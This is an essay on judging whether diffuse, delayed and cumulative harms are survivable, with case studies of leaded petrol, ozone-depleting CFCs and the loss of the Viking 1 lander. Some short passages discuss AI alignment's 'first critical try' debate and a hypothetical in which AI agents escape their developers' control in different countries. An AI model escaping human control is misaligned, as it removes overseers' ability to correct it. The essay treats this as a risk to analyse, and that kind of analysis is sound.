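# Judging survivability when harms are diffuse, delayed and cumulative

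## What it means for a cumulative harm to be survivable

A cumulative harm is damage that builds up from many separate contributions. Exhaust from a million cars can shorten lives in a city, even though exhaust from one car has no measurable effect on the air. Regulators usually judge each contribution separately, when they approve a product, grant a permit, set a maximum dose or investigate an accident. This works well for sudden disasters such as a dam failure, where nearly all of the danger comes from one decision. It works less well for harms that are diffuse, meaning spread over so many people or places that each share is too small to detect, and for harms that appear decades later or add to the damage from earlier decisions.

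Under the *survivability criterion*, a decision is permissible only if those affected could survive its worst credible outcome and still correct course. The name and wording are provisional and don't come from an established literature, but the idea is older. The criterion can be applied without judging whether the decision is wise or whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It is meant to protect trial and error by letting people try things that turn out badly, so long as they can stop, repair the damage and try something else.

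In practice the criterion tends to become a *per-decision bound*, a limit on the harm, or the probability of harm, that any one decision, product, dose or incident may carry. A *total limit* caps the combined harm from all decisions, and someone then has to divide it among them. A per-decision bound limits the total only if the number of decisions is also limited. Suppose a community can absorb 100 units of harm and each decision does 0.1 units, the most the bound allows. The 1,001st decision would pass every test that the first 1,000 passed, but it would push the total above 100. Ecologists use the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" for outcomes that nobody chose but that build up in this way.

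### Ruin and second chances

The older idea, the *ruin problem*, comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. In a ruin problem, at least one possible outcome is a loss beyond recovery. A gambler who loses everything cannot place another bet, however good that bet would have been. Mathematicians call zero an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it stays there.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues applied this idea from gambling to public policy. They consider a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, which looks reasonable if taken once. Anyone who takes it and survives has the same reason to take it again. The chance of ruin reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 exposures, exceeds 99 per cent after 50,000, and continues towards certainty. They conclude that policy makers should treat any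 genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

They also argue that ruin differs in kind from ordinary harm. Losing a whole system is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, because it also ends every future the system might have had. They therefore measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Permanent destruction then counts as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. Where harm could be both systemic and irreversible, they place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. In all other cases they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

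Treating ruin as infinitely bad is a problem because almost any action could conceivably lead to catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are zero for practical purposes, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. That is a fair answer for natural variations, but it doesn't help much with a new chemical. Also, repeated exposure makes ruin almost certain only if the risk stays roughly constant. If the first exposure carried a one in ten thousand risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in ten thousand, however many exposures there were. A society can therefore keep taking risks if learning from its near misses lowers the risk fast enough.

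The ruin argument has a further gap when applied to cumulative harm. In that argument, the probability of ruin accumulates over repeated exposures, each of which either destroys the player or leaves no trace, but a pollutant leaves a trace every time. Taleb and colleagues assign harms from a great many small events to ordinary risk management when no one event can dominate the total. For example, no single day could account for 99 per cent of a year's heart attacks. But if nothing removes them, small additions of this kind can push a system over a barrier as surely as one large shock can.

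*An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) finds a related weakness in expected utility, the standard method of weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. The proof assumes that values have an upper and lower limit. If those limits are 1,000 units in either direction, and one plan beats another by one unit of expected utility, then no outcome of an event with a probability below one in 4,000, however terrible, can reverse the ranking. Chichilnisky proposes adding a second term that gives catastrophe its own weight. An electricity company, for example, would maximise its expected output and also minimise its chance of a blackout.

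Chichilnisky's result matters more when decisions repeat. If people disregarded a one-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe in each of a thousand separate choices, the combined chance would be about 18 per cent. An expected-utility calculation over all thousand choices would include that 18 per cent, so the error here comes as much from judging the choices separately as from the formula. Chichilnisky also argues that the usual remedy, learning by experiment, fails for risks such as climate change because the damage is irreversible "in a timescale that matters". In the same practical sense, the *point of no return* here means the level of damage beyond which recovery is impossible or takes longer than anyone can plan for.

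People have also long disputed whether a failure with AI would leave a second chance. Some researchers hold that people must succeed in aligning very capable AI systems (making them reliably pursue what people intend) on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of this view, restated it in a May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

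The philosopher Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, accepts part of this and disputes the rest. Carlsmith notes that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Having no second chance is alarming only when failure is reasonably probable. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in settings that are safer but similar enough to learn from. Carlsmith argues that a core part of the worry is a separate claim, that experience with weaker AI systems will not teach enough about systems strong enough to take over. That claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

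Both sides of the dispute usually picture a single moment that decides the outcome. The literature on AI also distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk, and when risk is accumulative, it may be hard to say which try was the critical one.

### Keeping the means of correction

A mistake is survivable if those affected are alive afterward and can still correct course. A small error can remove that ability, as it did when the Viking 1 lander was lost.

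The lander touched down on Mars in July 1976 and was still sending weather data and pictures six years later. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, gives an account of its end from inside NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. By January 1982 three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Engineers tried deep discharging to restore them, but one battery lost 80 per cent of the regained capacity within four months. After a review by battery experts, the team wrote new instructions that would discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. A ground station in Australia transmitted them on 19 November 1982. (NASA's mission page dates the faulty command to 11 November, but Mudgway's report includes a day-by-day log.)

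No signal came back. A week later the team discovered that the new battery instructions had overwritten the main antenna's pointing directions in the computer's memory. The antenna now used battery settings as angles, so it would face Earth only by chance on particular days.

On an ordinary computer, this fault could have been easily fixed by sending the right numbers again, but Viking 1 could receive them only through the antenna that was pointing the wrong way. The lander began with two receivers, and one had failed earlier in the mission. The remaining receiver was permanently connected to the main antenna, so from then on every command from Earth depended on the pointing table. The loss of the first receiver was survivable, and the lander kept working without it, but that loss used up the margin that would have made the later mistake survivable.

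The engineers had foreseen part of the danger, and in January 1982 they installed a program that would make the lander transmit by itself if it heard nothing from Earth for about two months. This guarded against the failure of the second receiver, but the automatic signal relied on the same antenna and pointing table. For four months the team calculated where the antenna might be facing and sent long strings of commands, 312 of them in one session in February 1983. Some attempts failed because of new errors, including three transmissions that lacked a required sequence of bits. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced in April that contact probably could not be restored. Because nobody could inspect the lander, the explanation remains a strong inference from the memory layout.

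A similar error on a later spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, took five months to cause visible trouble. According to Scientific American, a review board found that an update sent in June had put antenna-pointing data in the wrong place in memory and altered the instructions for the solar panels. The spacecraft appeared to work normally until November, when a command moved one of the panels too far.

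### Four ways small harms build up

The simplest kind of build-up is a repeated independent risk. If each decision has a probability p of causing a disaster, then n decisions all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 1,000 decisions carries an independent 0.001 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. Keeping that overall chance below 1 per cent would require a risk of no more than about one in 100,000 per decision. Nothing physical accumulates in this case. The 1,000th decision is as dangerous as the first, even after 999 safe ones, which is partly why a good record reassures people so much while telling them so little about the risk.

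Harm can also add up against a fixed reserve. If every decision takes h units from a reserve of R, the reserve is gone after R/h decisions. Real reserves often receive gains as well as losses, and *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) models this formally. A decision maker starts with a budget B and repeatedly picks one of several options whose odds are unknown. Each choice adds or subtracts at most 1, and play stops permanently if the budget reaches zero. One of the paper's motivating examples is a clinical trial that doctors halt once sick patients outnumber cured ones by a chosen margin.

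For a single option that gains or loses exactly one unit, or leaves the budget unchanged, the chance of eventual ruin is the ratio of the loss probability to the gain probability, raised to the power B. With a 50 per cent chance of a gain and a 40 per cent chance of a loss, the ratio is 0.8, so a reserve of 10 gives an 11 per cent chance of ruin and a reserve of 20 gives about 1 per cent. If losses are at least as likely as gains, ruin is certain in the long run whatever the reserve. The per-decision bound is one unit in all of these cases, so survival cannot be judged from that bound alone.

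Riou and colleagues also show that when nobody knows which options are safe, a nearly optimal way to avoid ruin is to divide the reserve equally among the options and abandon any that has used up its share. This is in effect a total limit shared out in advance. With a reserve of 20, one option like the one above and another that loses at least as often as it gains, the chance of ruin goes back up to 11 per cent, because half of the reserve is used to find out which option is bad.

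Many harms fade with time. Soil bacteria break down a chemical, or a fish population regrows. Let S(t) be the *accumulated stock*, the amount of damage or harmful substance present in year t. Let r be the *recovery rate*, the share of it that disappears each year, and let e be the amount added each year. Then

S(t+1) = (1 − r)S(t) + e.

The stock stops changing when the yearly loss, rS, equals the yearly addition, e, so it settles at e/r. With one unit added a year and 5 per cent recovery, it settles at 20. With 1 per cent recovery it settles at 100, and with no recovery it never settles. The yearly addition is the number of decisions in a year multiplied by the harm from each, so doubling the number of permits doubles the final stock even if every permit meets the same standard. Slow recovery also makes the final level hard to see early on. At 1 per cent a year, a stock that will end near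 100 has reached only 50 after 69 years. If all additions then stopped, it would take another 69 years to fall to 25.

Some harms grow in proportion to their size, as an invasive plant does when each patch seeds new ones. If a stock S grows by a fraction g each year, it stands at S(0)(1 + g)^t after t years. At 7 per cent annual growth, a stock of 1 takes 68 years to reach 100, and it spends 58 of those years below 50. This growth continues after the original cause ends, and stops only if the stock is removed at a rate faster than g. Each year of delay leaves more to remove. A limit on new additions that leaves a wide margin of safety in the first decade may therefore be useless by the sixth.

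### When correction starts in time and finishes too late

Two delays determine whether people can stop a growing stock before the point of no return. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the harm until people who can act recognize it. The *correction delay* is the time from that recognition until the stock stops growing.

Suppose that a harm grows by one unit a year, never declines, and reaches the point of no return at 100 units. People notice it at 60 units, when they seem to have 40 years left. Replacing the technology, passing the laws and persuading the last users to change takes 50 years. If the harm keeps growing at the full rate throughout, it reaches 110 units.

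No single year did more than 1 per cent of the fatal damage, and people recognised the problem while a safe outcome was still possible, but they stopped ten years too late. Noticing at 50 units, or finishing within 40 years, would have brought the stock exactly to the limit, and doing either sooner would have left a margin. If additions had instead fallen steadily to zero over the same 50 years, only 25 more units would have arrived and the stock would have stopped at 85, also below the limit. Early partial cuts can therefore matter more than when the last source closes.

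The same warning leaves far less time to act when a harm amplifies its own growth. At 7 per cent a year, a stock that people notice at 60 reaches 100 in under eight years.

### Does slowness help?

A serious objection to worrying about gradual harm at all is that it ought to be easier to survive than a sudden catastrophe, which leaves no time to respond. Over decades, scientists can measure the harm, voters can complain and engineers can find substitutes. The arithmetic of delay also supports this objection. If the additions in the example above fall from 1 unit a year to 0.1 and nothing else changes, people still notice at 60 units, but only 5 more accumulate during the 50-year correction. The stock ends at 65, well below the limit.

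Carlsmith makes the same point about AI. He imagines one AI agent escaping its developer's control and another independently doing the same in a different country. If the escapes come a few days apart, people face both at once. If they come six months apart, people may have dealt with the first and regained full control before the second begins. He therefore thinks it is easier to prevent a loss of control that would need many failures over a long period than one that would need them in quick succession. But he adds that a world where failures spread over a long period could still add up to disaster is more worrying, because the failures need not be closely timed.

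The objection is right if its three assumptions hold, but slow harm tends to undermine them. The first is that people notice damage once it reaches a certain level, but diffuse harm may be invisible at any level unless someone deliberately looks for it. The second is that correction takes just as long when the harm is slower. But people easily put off dealing with a danger that is decades away, and each year they do, more people come to depend on its cause for their livelihood. The third is that the means of correction survive the wait, but they can fail long before they are needed, as a receiver on Viking 1 did years ahead of time.

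Nine cases can serve as tests of which of these effects is larger, five from environmental and public health and four from AI. Each test depends on what limit applied to single decisions, what happened to the total harm, and whether correction came in time. The objection stands if people generally recognised the harm early and the total then fell. It fails where the total kept rising for decades after there was good evidence of harm, or where everyone who caused the damage will die before recovery is complete. The sample somewhat favours the objection because it cannot include harms that nobody has noticed yet. Much of the outcome in the AI cases is still undecided.

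### Survivable and acceptable

Whether a harm is survivable and whether it is acceptable are separate questions. If 300 million people in a country use a product that gives each of them a one-in-100,000 chance of death each year, about 3,000 of them will die annually. These deaths don't endanger the country or its ability to change course, so the harm is survivable for the country, though not for the people who die. Whether the harm is acceptable depends on what the product is for, who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it and how cheaply a safer product could replace it.

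Whether a harm is survivable thus depends on who counts as "those affected". Taleb and colleagues consider only society as a whole, and leave an individual's ruin largely to individual preference. That is reasonable for a theory of extinction, but a poor guide to a pollutant that ruins one fishing village and spares the nation. An analyst who wants to call a harm survivable can usually do so by defining the affected group more broadly. Taleb and colleagues also accept grounds for caution other than ruin. They note that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, although no one thought smoking would end civilisation.

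## Leaded petrol and harm too small to see in one person

American filling stations sold leaded petrol for more than seventy years. The lead came from tetraethyl lead, a liquid added to stop engine "knock", the premature ignition of fuel that limits an engine's power. Every car that burned the fuel put a little lead into the air and dust, and this lead did lasting damage to young children's brains. The damage to any one child was usually too slight for a parent or doctor to notice. Leaded petrol never threatened the country's survival, so it shows that a survivable harm can still be far from acceptable.

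### Warnings without measurements

Researchers at General Motors discovered the additive in December 1921. A penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). In October 1922, before the product went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service about "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets.

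Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, traced the letter through the Service's files. One official wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them refused because they might take a year and ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, wrote to the chairman of DuPont instead. Thomas Midgley, who led the research at General Motors and later invented the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, though it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

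The Surgeon General's letter already contained the reason ordinary use would be a poor experiment. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote him as writing that lead poisoning is "of the cumulative type" and often results from tiny daily doses. Waiting a year or two for customers to fall ill would not reveal such harm.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the first known deaths came from making it. Five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died over five days in October 1924. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Other workers had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

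The deaths alarmed the public, but manufacturers could promise to prevent more of them by sealing the vats, issuing masks and watching their workers more closely. These measures would not protect people from exhaust in the streets. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, told the conference that factories could be made safer, "but how can you control the whole country?"

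The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson made the most accurate forecast in 1925. He predicted that "the development of lead poisoning will come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government became aware of the poisoning. By the late 1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe was a young doctor General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate its tetraethyl lead plants. He told the conference that the company would immediately stop distributing leaded petrol if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists" for the public. But he objected to discarding what he considered such a useful material on the basis of opinion.

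Nriagu (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that this was a safe offer for the company. If lead in petrol proved harmless, the company would have been right to keep selling it, and if it was harmful, the public would carry the risk during the long time it took to prove it. A New York doctor who had treated the injured workers proposed the opposite rule, that the makers should withhold the fuel until somebody had conclusively shown it wasn't poisonous.

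Kehoe had a point, because the critics had little direct evidence about exhaust, and a society that banned every suspect product would have to ban a great many. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, wrote privately that the case against lead would apply equally to a thousand and one other hazards of modern life. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had created to sell the additive. But a rule that waits for proof works only if people keep looking for it, and the search soon stopped.

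After the conference, a committee of medical experts had about seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and it said the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research. According to Needleman and Gee, General Motors and Ethyl then conducted and funded every study of the additive for the next forty years.

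### Limits on a gallon and on a person

In 1926 the Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and Ethyl agreed to it. This was a per-decision bound because it limited the lead in each gallon but not the total number of gallons. According to Nriagu's figures, American vehicles were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1970s.

The same arithmetic can cancel out an improvement. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies from around the world that had measured a population's blood lead more than once. In Mumbai, the concentration of lead in petrol roughly halved between 1985 and 1995, but petrol consumption roughly doubled and blood lead hardly changed.

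The industry's main defence was a different limit, on the amount of lead in a person's body. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed lead, that the body could cope with it, that it did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years and looked for signs of harm that a doctor could detect in a physical examination. His work led to limits of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

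If there were a true threshold below which lead did no harm, limiting each person's dose would be enough. As long as nobody exceeded the threshold, the total harm across 200 million people would be zero. Without a threshold, small harms can add up to a large one. Suppose that each microgram of lead per decilitre of blood lowers a child's IQ by a fifth of a point. At 15 micrograms the loss is 3 points, which no examination would detect, but across 20 million children it adds up to 60 million points. Kehoe looked only for visible illness, so his experiments couldn't show whether there was a threshold.

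The limit also had to cover lead from every source, since children took it in from paint, food cans, water pipes and soil as well as exhaust. The maker of any one product could truthfully say that its own contribution left most children below 60.

### Natural lead and children's teeth

Kehoe claimed that lead was a natural and normal part of human chemistry because he found it in supposedly unexposed people. He tested factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and then farmers from a remote village outside Mexico City. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains that both groups had been exposed. The workers shared a plant with the people who made the additive, and the farmers ate from lead-glazed dishes.

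Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, exposed the mistake. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. He then looked for places that modern pollution had not reached, and measured lead in ancient mummies, deep-water tuna and old layers of Greenland ice. In 1965 he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and, as Caltech recounts, carried up to 100 times as much lead as people had before industry.

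Patterson wanted scientists to call modern lead levels "typical" instead of "normal", and to keep "natural" for levels from before human contamination. The gap between typical and natural levels was larger than anyone then knew. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre for pre-industrial blood. Kehoe's limit for children was 3,750 times that level.

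That comparison did not show that typical levels were harmful. Kehoe, who reviewed Patterson's paper before publication, recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said there was no evidence of a danger to public health. Patterson argued that people respond to a poison along a continuum, with classical lead poisoning only at the extreme end. He was right, but nobody had yet looked for milder effects in a large group of apparently healthy children.

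Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, published such a study in 1979. Blood tests were a poor measure of a child's past exposure, because lead stays in the bloodstream for only about 38 days before it moves into bone. A child who had swallowed a lot of lead at two could have an unremarkable blood test at seven. Needleman therefore collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Teeth retain lead, so he could measure accumulated exposure rather than only the most recent. Children with more lead in their teeth behaved worse in class and had IQs about 5 points lower on average.

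A study like this can't prove on its own that lead was the cause, because children exposed to more lead may differ in other ways. As late as 1988, a British expert group accepted that the evidence was consistent with a small effect but would not say that ordinary urban exposure was definitely harmful. The evidence became much stronger when researchers combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children. Even children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 micrograms had measurable losses, and the researchers found no sign of a safe threshold.

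They also found that the first few micrograms did the most damage. A rise from below 1 to 10 micrograms was associated with a loss of about 6 IQ points, considerably more than a rise from 10 to 20. When each extra microgram does less harm than the last, spreading the same amount of poison across more people increases the total harm. Suppose the first 10 micrograms lower a child's IQ by 6 points and the next 10 lower it by 2. One child at 20 micrograms and another at zero lose 8 points between them, but two children at 10 lose 12.

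### From 60 to 3.5

The US government has repeatedly lowered the blood lead level it considers a concern in children. The threshold was 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s, 40 and then 30 in the 1970s, 25 in the 1980s and 10 in the early 1990s. It later fell to 5, and in 2021 to 3.5. The average American child in 1976 had 13.7 micrograms per decilitre, less than a quarter of the 1960s threshold but nearly four times the current one.

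Even the present figure does not mark a safe dose. Ritter (2026), in *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide*, notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it at the 97.5th percentile for children aged one to five. It identifies the one child in forty with the most lead, so that doctors and officials know whom to help first. Such a number can mislead. In 1982 the British government chose an "action level" of 25 after a survey had found that the vast majority of people were already below it, so meeting the target required no further action.

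### How a few points become a large loss

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) made the fullest attempt to add up the damage in the United States, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They started with national health surveys that took blood from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No comparable surveys existed for earlier years, so they worked out how closely blood lead followed leaded petrol consumption from 1976 to 1993 and used that relationship to estimate children's levels back to 1940. They then applied published estimates of the IQ loss at each blood level to everyone born since 1940 who was alive in 2015.

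The total loss was 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person in the country. More than 170 million people had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. People born from 1966 to 1970 were the worst affected, losing an average of 5.9 points.

Nobody would notice a gap of 5 IQ points between two classmates, and the industry dismissed Needleman's result as small. Across a whole population, the effect is easiest to see in the number of very low and very high scores. IQ tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so in a million children about 23,000 score below 70, a common cut-off in diagnosing intellectual disability. If every child loses 5 points, that number rises to about 48,000, and the number scoring above 130 falls from about 23,000 to about 10,000. Most of the children who newly fall below 70 were already close to it, but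 crossing the cut-off can change what schooling and support they need.

By the same calculation, a uniform loss of 5.9 IQ points among the 20.8 million Americans born from 1966 to 1970 would raise the number scoring below 70 from about 470,000 to about 1.1 million. The real losses were uneven, so this is a rough illustration, not a count of cases.

The 824 million figure is also much less certain than it looks. For anyone born before the mid-1970s, it depends on the assumption that petrol and blood lead had the same relationship before 1976 as afterwards. Lead already in city soil could have distorted that relationship. On the other hand, the method may miss very high exposures from old paint and pipes, and McFarland and colleagues think that measuring blood instead of bone probably led them to underestimate the loss. The figure covers lead from all sources, so it overstates the loss from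 petrol alone. It is still good evidence that the total loss ran to hundreds of millions of points.

### What fell quickly and what stayed

The phase-out began partly to protect catalytic converters, which car makers planned to fit to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. Lead ruins the platinum inside them. Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule based on health, because lead could return if somebody found a substitute for platinum. The agency issued that rule in 1973, ordering a gradual cut in the lead content of all petrol.

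Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing among other things that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. They won at first, but an appeal court upheld the rule in 1976. The judges held that the agency did not have to assess lead from petrol only "in and of itself" and could consider its cumulative impact with lead from other sources. That ended the argument that each source was harmless alone, at least for a single substance. Adding up exposures to several different chemicals is harder.

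Blood lead fell almost as soon as petrol lead did. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol dropped by half, and the average American's blood lead dropped by 37 per cent. By 1995, when the phase-out was complete, blood lead had fallen by more than 90 per cent. The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood went from 78 per cent in the late 1970s to about 4 per cent in the early 1990s. Bans on lead in house paint and food cans helped, but blood lead closely tracked the amount of lead used in petrol from year to year, and it fell in country after country as each removed lead from its fuel. Algeria became the last country to do so in 2021.

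This supports the view that slow harm leaves time for correction. Once governments acted, the main source of exposure shrank within a few years, and later generations of children grew up with far less lead. But the EPA's rule came half a century after Clark's warning, and most of the Americans with the largest losses were born in the last twenty-five years of that delay.

Other damage has barely begun to be undone. Chen and colleagues expect lead to remain in the topsoil for centuries, and wind and traffic lift it back into the air. Leaded petrol is still the source of 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles, more than two decades after Britain stopped general sales. Lead also stays in the bones of people who absorbed it as children, and returns to their blood during pregnancy or when their bones thin with age.

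The lost IQ points are mostly permanent. McFarland and colleagues project that the total will fall by about 1 per cent a year, to 709 million by 2030, mainly because people who grew up with leaded petrol will have died.

### The survival test gives permission every time

If American officials had applied the survivability criterion to leaded petrol in 1926, they would have permitted its sale. The worst credible outcome was the one Henderson had described, in which slow poisoning spread through most of the population before anybody acted. The country could survive that and still remove the lead afterwards. The criterion would also have permitted the sale in 1965, when Patterson published his findings, and in the early 1970s, when emissions were near their peak. Each judgement would have been correct, because the country did survive and later removed the lead.

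A limit on the total would not have helped if it had been set at what the country could survive, because the combined harm from every gallon ever sold was far less than that.

Counting only the children as "those affected" doesn't solve the problem either. A child who loses 5 IQ points still survives, grows up and makes decisions, and will probably never know that anything happened. The child cannot get the points back, so a very strict reading of "correct course" might rule out the harm, but it would also rule out almost any activity that ever causes a permanent injury.

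A better objection comes from the second half of the criterion, which requires people to keep the ability to correct course. For forty years, the companies that sold the additive paid for nearly all the research that could have shown a correction was needed. Henderson lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil after declining to join an industry-funded study. Patterson lost his with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. If the criterion had covered the means of detecting harm, officials in 1926 could have made the sale conditional on the government funding the long-term study its own experts had asked for. Lead might then have been removed from petrol decades earlier, though the evidence would still have come from harm to the first generation of children.

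To rule out the harm altogether, officials would have had to ask whether it was acceptable. Much of it fell on children, who had no say. Black children bore more than white children, with average blood lead levels of 20.8 and 14.9 micrograms per decilitre among three- to five-year-olds in the late 1970s. The benefit was a cheaper way to get more power from an engine, and there were alternatives, including alcohol blends, which also prevented knock. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on petrol that was 30 per cent alcohol, though he thought that making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost too much.

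Needleman and Gee cite a later estimate that lower blood lead brings an economic gain of 100 to 300 billion dollars for each year's births in the United States. With those figures, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have been enough to reject leaded petrol, without any argument that it risked ruin. Nobody could have done that analysis in 1926, because nobody had measured how small amounts of lead affected children.

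## Ozone-depleting chemicals and harm that outlasts its cause

Thomas Midgley's refrigerants were far safer than his petrol additive by every test chemists then applied. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could kill a household. In 1928 Midgley's team at General Motors identified a replacement, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Two years later he inhaled a lungful in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans.

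One spray can was as harmless as the demonstration suggested, but together the world's CFCs thinned the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation and so protects people from skin cancer and cataracts. In this case governments limited the total before the damage became catastrophic, although the ozone over Antarctica will probably not recover until the second half of this century.

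### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere and don't dissolve in rain. Winds spread them around the planet, and rising air, mostly in the tropics, slowly carries them into the stratosphere, where most ozone lies. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a CFC molecule apart and free a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom then reacts with ozone (O₃):

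Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a single oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine. One chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

The damage is much worse over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, explains that a ring of winds called the polar vortex encloses very cold air there, and thin clouds form in it. The stable chlorine compounds turn back into reactive ones on the cloud particles, and the returning spring sunlight sets off rapid ozone destruction. This creates the ozone hole, a region of severe loss that opens every September and October. The ozone above a typical place would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick if it were all pressed together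 at ground level, compared with about 1 millimetre for the ozone above the South Pole on 17 October 2026.

### Why halving emissions would not have been enough

CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are chemically stable, but that stability also makes them last a long time in the air. Only ultraviolet light high in the stratosphere destroys them in large amounts, and only a small part of the world's air passes through that region each year. As a result, a molecule of CFC-11, once common in foam, lasts about 52 years on average, and a molecule of CFC-12, the main refrigerant, lasts about 102 years. The share of each gas that disappears from the air in a year is roughly one divided by its lifetime, which is about 1.9 per cent for CFC-11 and about 1 per cent for CFC-12.

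In the stock formula, the amount in the air falls only when the yearly addition, e, is smaller than the yearly loss, rS. Suppose a gas has a lifetime of 100 years and factories have released one unit of it every year for 30 years. About 26 units are now in the air, and 1 per cent of that, or 0.26 units, disappears each year. Emissions must fall by 74 per cent just to stop the stock from growing. If they fall by half, the stock keeps rising towards 50 units, nearly twice its present size.

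The necessary cut is larger still if emissions have been growing. When emissions and the stock both grow by a fraction g each year, the stock equals e/(g + r), where e is annual emissions and r is the fraction of the stock removed naturally each year. Removal then offsets only r/(g + r) of emissions. With 5 per cent growth and 1 per cent removal, it offsets one sixth, so emissions must fall by 83 per cent before the concentration stops rising.

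The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Even with that cut, the concentration of the longest-lived gases would have kept rising. The treaty worked because its members could tighten it without negotiating a new one. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

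### From hypothesis to treaty in thirteen years

In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in *Nature* that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed these gases, so they would rise to the stratosphere and break up there, releasing chlorine that would attack ozone.

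The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans within about five years. World production fell for a while, but the bans did not limit total production, and growing use in refrigeration, foam and industrial cleaning brought it back near its 1974 level by the mid-1980s.

In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone had fallen by more than a third above their Halley station, where staff had measured it from the ground since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that the damage was far worse than anyone had forecast. The forecasts had left out the reactions on polar clouds.

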